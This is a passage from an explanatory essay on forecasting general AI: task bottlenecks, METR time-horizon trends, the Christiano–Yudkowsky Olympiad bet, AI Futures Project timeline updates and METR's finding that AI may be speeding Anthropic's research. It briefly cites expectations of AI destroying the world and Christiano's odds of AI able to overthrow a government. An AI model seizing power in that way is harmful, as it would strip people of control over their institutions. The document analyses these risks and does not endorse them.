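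Self-driving cars and coding agents also differ in how long it takes to check their work. Someone who supervises a self-driving car has to sit in it for the whole trip, so the company saves almost no labor until the car can run without a supervisor. A programmer can often review in ten minutes what would have taken a day to write, so coding agents were worth using while they still made many mistakes. Use of software agents should therefore grow more smoothly than use of robotaxis, with a smaller jump when supervision is no longer needed.

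But driving is one task, and Karpathy thinks software has far more ways to go wrong. He also expects agents to face the same problems with law, insurance and public hostility that self-driving cars have. People have disabled Waymo's cars by putting traffic cones on them, and he wonders what the equivalent will be for agents.

### One weak task can hold back the rest

Most jobs consist of several tasks, so an agent that can do only one of them may not change the job much. In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer proposed a theory of production named after the O-ring, the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*. In his model, the value of a product depends on the quality of each task, multiplied together, so one badly done task can waste the work on the others.

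If an agent does nine of a job's ten tasks at 99% of full quality and the tenth at 50%, the result has 46% of its possible value. Perfecting the nine strong tasks would raise that only to 50%, while bringing the weak task up to 99% would raise it to 90%.

The same thing happens with time. Suppose the ten tasks take a worker equally long, and AI takes them over one by one, doing each almost instantly. With one task automated, the worker can produce 11% more. With five automated, output doubles, and with nine it is ten times the original. If *a* is the automated share of the work, output is multiplied by 1/(1 − *a*). The same formula gives the level at which Fermi's pile settled before it became self-sustaining. Automating the last task removes the limit human time set on output, even if that task was no harder than the first.

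In practice something else would soon become the limit, such as the number of customers or the supply of computers. A worker with nine of ten tasks automated can also focus on the tenth and do it better, so the worker may be worth more to the company than ever just before the last task is automated. The effect would also be smaller than in the model for jobs where the tasks are not really linked. For example, a translator's clients can still use a good translation if the invoice is late.

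For forecasters, this matters most in AI research. Newsroom America mentions a METR study from November 2026 which found that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. In the simple model, automating half the work would double the pace, and a tenfold speed-up would require automating 90%. The remaining tasks seem to be those that require judgment, such as choosing a research direction, where training is difficult because success is slow to confirm. If judgment is the last weak task, a fairly ordinary improvement in it could speed up research more than all the earlier progress in coding. An average score would barely show this. In the ten-task example, average quality rises from 94% to 99% while the value of the work nearly doubles.

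## What the views predicted and how the predictions fared

Forecasting general AI means turning a view about what is missing into a date. If the missing piece is an insight, as Deutsch and Byrnes think, forecasters have no trend to extend and can only guess the chance that it arrives in a given year. At 5% a year, the median wait is 13.5 years, and if ten years pass without the insight, the median wait is a further 13.5 years. On the gradual view, forecasters choose a measure, fit a curve and extend it to the level they care about. Those who think the missing piece is reliability can count the nines of reliability still needed and divide by the number that developers add each year.

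A forecast based on an unknown insight is very hard to refute. If the insight has a 5% chance of arriving each year, it could arrive next year, but it also has about a one in eight chance of taking more than 40 years, so almost any outcome fits the forecast. Forecasts based on trends or on counting nines of reliability can be proved wrong within a few years, and some already have been.

### Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad

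In November 2021, Christiano and Yudkowsky looked for a prediction they disagreed on and found one about the International Mathematical Olympiad. Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022) records that he put the chance that an AI could win gold at any of the four contests from 2022 to 2025 below 8%, and the chance that one could solve a contest's hardest problem below 4%. Yudkowsky put the chance that AI would be capable of gold by the end of 2025 above 16%.

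In July 2025, an experimental OpenAI model reached the gold-medal standard at the International Math Olympiad. *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (Willison, 2025) quotes the company's Alexander Wei as saying that the model had two sessions of four and a half hours, with no tools or internet, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. It solved five of the six problems and missed the last, which was also the hardest for the human contestants.

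Yudkowsky was closer, though he had given an AI only a 16% chance of winning gold and Christiano had given it 8%. Christiano had worked out in advance how much credit the winner should get. Because Yudkowsky's probability was twice as high, someone who had trusted them equally would now give Yudkowsky twice the weight. If no AI had won gold, Christiano would have gained only a factor of 92/84, or about 1.1. When a commenter objected that a factor of two was far too much, Christiano agreed that a smaller change would be reasonable, since neither he nor Yudkowsky had thought carefully about the question.

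The result is weak evidence about thresholds. Christiano based his figure on old problems and medal cutoffs, and his argument that weak versions come first doesn't depend on that figure. Steady but fast progress in mathematics would also have produced a gold medal by 2025. Christiano had written that a win would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to perhaps 40%, so he treated it as evidence about when transformative AI would arrive.

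A gold medal can also depend on luck in which problems are set. One commenter, who had served on the jury of a similar contest, pointed out that five of the six problems in 2015 were types a specialized program might solve, so a narrow system could have won gold that year. OpenAI's result is better evidence of generality because, according to Wei, the company did not use a narrow method built for the task.

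Christiano and Yudkowsky also looked for an outcome that Yudkowsky considered very unlikely and Christiano did not. They found no clean disagreement that would resolve "before the end of days". Christiano suggested betting on economic growth, and gave a 25% chance of four consecutive years of growth above 10% before 2045. But Yudkowsky expects AI to destroy the world before such growth could last four years, so he could collect his winnings only when the end of the world was already near.

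### Ngo's estimates for the end of 2025

Ngo's 2023 post *Clarifying and predicting AGI* is easier to grade. He thought existing systems were already one-second AGIs, close to being one-minute AGIs, and a couple of years away from being one-hour AGIs. He also listed things he considered more likely than not by the end of 2025. The table compares four of his predictions with what happened.

| Prediction for the end of 2025 | Outcome |
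|---|---|
| AI designs, codes and distributes whole apps, except the most complex | Largely right, judging by programmers' accounts from that winter |
| AI beats any human at any computer task that takes an office worker ten minutes | Wrong: on tests of using a computer by sight, METR found horizons of a few minutes at most |
| The best humans are still better at pursuing a plan over several days | Right: the best model's 50% horizon was about five hours, on software tasks |
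| The best humans are still better at proving new theorems | Right, but OpenAI's model solved hundreds of open problems within the next ten months |

Ngo predicted fairly well how long a task AI could handle. He was most clearly wrong about a ten-minute task, which he expected AI to master before much longer ones. That task came from a field where AI lagged, which supports the commenter who told him that the kind of work matters more than its length. This also fits gradual progress, although someone who expected a late threshold would have predicted much the same by 2025.

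In the comments, Ngo guessed that *t* would grow tenfold every year and a half, which meant AI would be able to work coherently over several days in 2029 or 2030. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, expected the growth to accelerate because he thought AI would generalize from shorter tasks to longer ones and soon help with AI research. He predicted that *t* would be 100 seconds in 2025 and 2,000 seconds in 2026, with no limit in 2027. In his version of Ngo's view, *t* would be 25 seconds in 2025, 100 in 2026 and 500 in 2027.

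METR's horizons for software soon far exceeded both sets of predictions, but *t* covers most intellectual work, so software alone can't show who was closer. The two guesses for 2025 differ by a factor of four, much less than horizons differ between fields. Kokotajlo regretted that his predictions and Ngo's would not diverge strongly until it was almost too late to act on the answer.

### Karpathy's decade

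Karpathy's October 2025 guess that agents would need about a decade to work like employees can't be checked until 2035. In December 2025 he switched to coding with agents. That counts against the idea that agents would be of little use until they were almost perfectly reliable, but it doesn't refute his guess, since he still had to review their work.

The Princeton reliability scores allow a rough check on Karpathy's guess of a decade. Going from 90% to 99.999% success adds four nines, so ten years would mean one nine every two and a half years. On the airline test, the failure rate of Google's Flash models fell from 41% to 19% in 13 months. At that pace, adding one nine takes 3.3 years and adding four takes 13. The failure rate of OpenAI's models fell from 40% to 20.5% in four months, fast enough to add four nines in under five years. Karpathy's guess lies between the two, but each pace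 is based on only two models and 26 tasks. The failures that remain at 99% may also differ in kind from those that developers removed on the way to 80%.

Forecasters who looked only at coding expected much earlier dates. Kokotajlo now runs the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group. It defines an "automated coder" as AI so good that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using it. In spring 2026, he moved his median date for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

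### Extending METR's trend

The most common trend forecast extends METR's time horizons, which have doubled about every seven months measured from 2019, every 131 days measured from 2023, or every 89 days measured from 2024. Some of the apparent acceleration came from a change in the tasks METR used. With the original tasks, METR estimated a doubling time of 165 days since 2023. The enlarged set lowered its estimates for GPT-4 and raised the one for GPT-5 by 55%, which made the estimated growth between them faster.

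In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of 12 hours. That horizon must double 3.8 times before agents have even odds on a task of one working month, or about 167 hours. Reaching 99% success on such a task takes longer. On the constant-hazard model, the 99% horizon is 1/69 of the 50% horizon, so it reaches any given length about 6.1 doublings later. On a Weibull curve with a shape parameter of 0.6, where the hazard falls during a task, the 99% horizon is about 1/1,160 of the 50% horizon, so the lag is 10.2 doublings.

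| Doubling time | One-month tasks at 50% | Extra wait for 99%, constant hazard | Extra wait for 99%, Weibull |
|---|---|---|---|
| 196 days | February 2028 | 3.3 years | 5.5 years |
| 131 days | June 2027 | 2.2 years | 3.7 years |
| 89 days | January 2027 | 1.5 years | 2.5 years |

The same starting point therefore gives dates from mid-2028 to the second half of 2033 for 99% success on month-long tasks. The choice of curve matters about as much as the choice of pace, and nobody has measured a 99% horizon that could show which curve is right. The dates in the table also depend on the curve keeping its shape as agents improve. An agent that learned to catch its own rare mistakes could go from 50% to 99% success much sooner.

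Predictions based on trends have a mixed record. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, wrote that there had been reasonable arguments for a sudden acceleration, because companies were greatly increasing the amount of reinforcement learning. This might have produced a time horizon of eight hours by August 2025, but METR's first estimate for GPT-5 was a little over two hours. Greenblatt concluded that progress in 2025 had been perhaps 50% faster than the historical rate, without any very large jumps.

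An earlier forecast was wrong in the other direction. In 2020 Cotra estimated when developers would have enough computing power to train transformative AI. A review quoted in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 predictions* found that she had been close on spending and on the price of computing, but had assumed that algorithms would become 30% more efficient each year, when the real figure was about 200%. Over five years, algorithms become about four times as efficient at the first rate and 243 times as efficient at the second. She had taken her rate mainly from one paper about one image-recognition task.

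METR has too few long tasks for the newest models, so forecasters now also have trouble measuring the trend they want to extend. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an analysis of Claude Mythos Preview, instead converted the model's score on a benchmark index into a time horizon and got 87 hours. That is probably too high. Naam reports that the model's 80% horizon was about four hours. If its 50% horizon was four to ten times longer, as for earlier models, the 50% horizon would be between 16 and 40 hours.

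### When each doubling takes less time than the last

Some forecasters expect doublings to speed up. If the first takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the first *n* doublings take

4 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9ⁿ⁻¹) = 40 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months

The doublings never take more than 40 months in total, however many there are. A 12-hour horizon grows to about six working years in 26 months and to more than 6,000 in 35. At month 40 the formula gives an infinite horizon. If every doubling took four months, the horizon at month 40 would be only six working years.

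The end date depends on how much less time each doubling takes than the one before, which is very hard to measure. If the reduction is 5% instead of 10%, the end date moves from 40 months to 80, and at 20% it moves to 20. These cases are hard to tell apart from early data. The first five doublings take 16.4 months if each is 10% shorter than the last, and 20 months if they don't shrink at all. That difference is less than one doubling, and METR's margin of error for Claude Opus 4.5 was about one doubling in each direction.

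The usual argument for such a curve is that people have no fixed horizon. Competent engineers aren't stopped by a project's length alone, even if it lasts ten years, because they notice and repair mistakes and learn the job as they go. For AI to match people at projects of every length, its horizon would have to pass every finite number, but an ordinary exponential is still finite at any date. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it was unclear whether any finite horizon would correspond to an automated coder, which was one reason they began to use other measures.

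The argument is weaker for people who are new to a task. In METR's tests, their 50% horizon was only about an hour and a half. Long human-run projects also fail more often than short ones, though seldom because someone lost track of what they were doing.

A steady fall in the error rate can produce an infinite horizon because of how the horizon is calculated. Suppose an agent makes a mistake that it fails to repair on 4% of steps, and developers cut this rate by one percentage point a year. Its 50% horizon rises from 17 steps to 23, 35 and 69, then becomes infinite in the fourth year. The last improvement was the same size as the others, and nothing new happened inside the agent that year. The horizon grew so quickly because it is inversely proportional to the error rate, just as the neutron level in Fermi's pile was inversely proportional to 1 − *k*.

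Such an agent would still have crossed a practical threshold, because its employer could leave it working on a project indefinitely. But it need not be general. An agent that succeeds at 60% of tasks at every length and always fails at the other 40% has an infinite 50% horizon and no 80% horizon.

### The AI Futures Project's November 2026 update

In April 2025, Kokotajlo and his colleagues published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superhuman within months. By then, Kokotajlo's median forecast had moved from 2027 to 2028, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. Progress then seemed to fall behind the scenario. The group later estimated that AI's speed-up of research was only 17% of what the scenario had predicted for that date.

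In November 2026 the group reversed course and moved its forecasts earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher", meaning AI that a company would give up all its human researchers to keep, will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. In August, Kokotajlo had given even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. Eli Lifland's median had been about 2030, according to Zvi's *Quickly, There's No Time*.

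Their main evidence was METR's investigation of Anthropic, published five days earlier. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, with access to data on training, computing power and unreleased models. METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be 1.3 to 3 times. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that, on Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores, the pace since October 2025 was 1.9 times the earlier pace, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

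METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 (roughly 2 to the power 0.8). In August, the chance of such a speed-up by November had been less than 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of their model.

They turned this number into dates in several ways. Extending the recent improvement in AI's "research taste", or its skill at choosing experiments, gave July or September 2027. Extending the speed-ups that employees reported gave mid-2028. The runs of their own model that matched the 1.7 figure gave a median date of February 2027. Requiring those runs to also match a speed-up of 1.2 times in May gave later dates.

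The last method is weak because a model that gave an observation less than a 4% chance may be wrong, and its few matching runs may match for the wrong reasons. Lifland and colleagues looked for what had gone wrong and reached no strong conclusion. Zvi, who agrees with the direction of the update, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

### How feedback could produce a rapid rise

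Suppose AI has doubled the pace of research, so that a year's worth of progress at the old pace now takes six months. The better AI that results speeds up the next year's worth, but the next discoveries are harder to find. Let *q* be the ratio of the time each year's worth takes to the time the previous one took. If *q* stays constant, the times add up as they did for the shrinking doublings.

| *q* | Time for ten years' worth of progress | Time for any amount of progress |
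|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 months | Never more than 12 months |
| 0.9 | 39 months | Never more than 60 months |
| 1.1 | 96 months | No limit |

In reality, computing power or some other physical limit would end the process long before progress became infinite. But the difference between the rows is large, and it depends on whether *q* is above or below 1. Below 1, each improvement in AI speeds up research by more than the next improvement gets harder. Fermi's pile had the same kind of threshold. The AI in the first row doesn't need a new way of reasoning, and it may improve by small steps throughout, with most of them coming in the same year.

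Christiano's current view shows how close the gradual view can come to Yudkowsky's. In his November 2026 lectures, he argued that AI will probably start automating AI research, as it has started automating mathematics, and that much faster gains will follow within a year or two (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026, *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*). Zvi's *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* reports that he also gave about a one in three chance that, without a slowdown, AI powerful enough to overthrow a government could exist within a year.

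In 2018, Christiano forecast that world output would probably double over four years before it first doubled in one. Output is still growing at about its old rate, so if superintelligence arrived in 2027 and doubled output within a year or so, the slower doubling would not have come first. That would not refute his forecast outright, because he had always given this outcome about a one in three chance. But the years of warning that made his argument from competition reassuring would not have come.

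### Reasons to doubt the speed-up

Outsiders can't check METR's central finding. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, and METR conceded that the public has to rely on its judgment more than is ideal. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. Critics quoted in Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) add that METR depends on Anthropic's cooperation for access.

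The index may exaggerate because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and AI improves fastest at those. METR also warned that the comparison period may have been unusually slow, which would make ordinary progress afterwards look like an acceleration. The finding covers one company, and much of it depends on models that nobody outside it has used. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that someone who looked only at public models could argue that progress jumped once, at Mythos, and otherwise kept the same pace.

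Reports from inside companies are poor evidence of how much AI speeds up research. Anthropic's employees estimated in October that AI made them about 12 times as productive, which METR treated as very weak evidence. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports eight times as much code per engineer per day, but says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Thomas Kwa of METR reasoned that if other research work is a strict bottleneck and used to take half of everyone's time, even infinitely fast coding could only double useful output. So if engineers now produce eight times as much code, AI has sped up the other work too, that work was never a strict bottleneck, or much of the extra code is of little use.

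Controlled experiments have found smaller effects, but they are out of date and probably biased downward. In METR's (2026) follow-up study of open-source developers, new recruits took about 4% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 15% less to 9% more. Some developers refused to take part or withheld tasks because they didn't want to do that work without AI, so the experiment missed many of the tasks where AI helped most.

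The feedback could also be real but weaken. AI research needs experiments, and experiments need chips, so a thousand times as many researchers would soon be waiting for computers. METR saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind about this several times during the investigation and had little confidence in the conclusion. According to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026), Christiano grants that machine learning is "messier" than mathematics and more limited by computing power, but replies that it also gets far more money and attention.

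Faster research may not spread evenly to other work either. An AI researcher can test a new training method overnight, but a drug trial may still take five years. If models still need practice on each kind of task, faster research could produce models that excel at programming and mathematics well before it produced one that negotiates well. If researchers found a way for models to learn from very few examples, which Patel thinks is the missing ability, the need for practice would matter much less. A gradual speed-up in research would then have led to the kind of insight Byrnes is waiting for.
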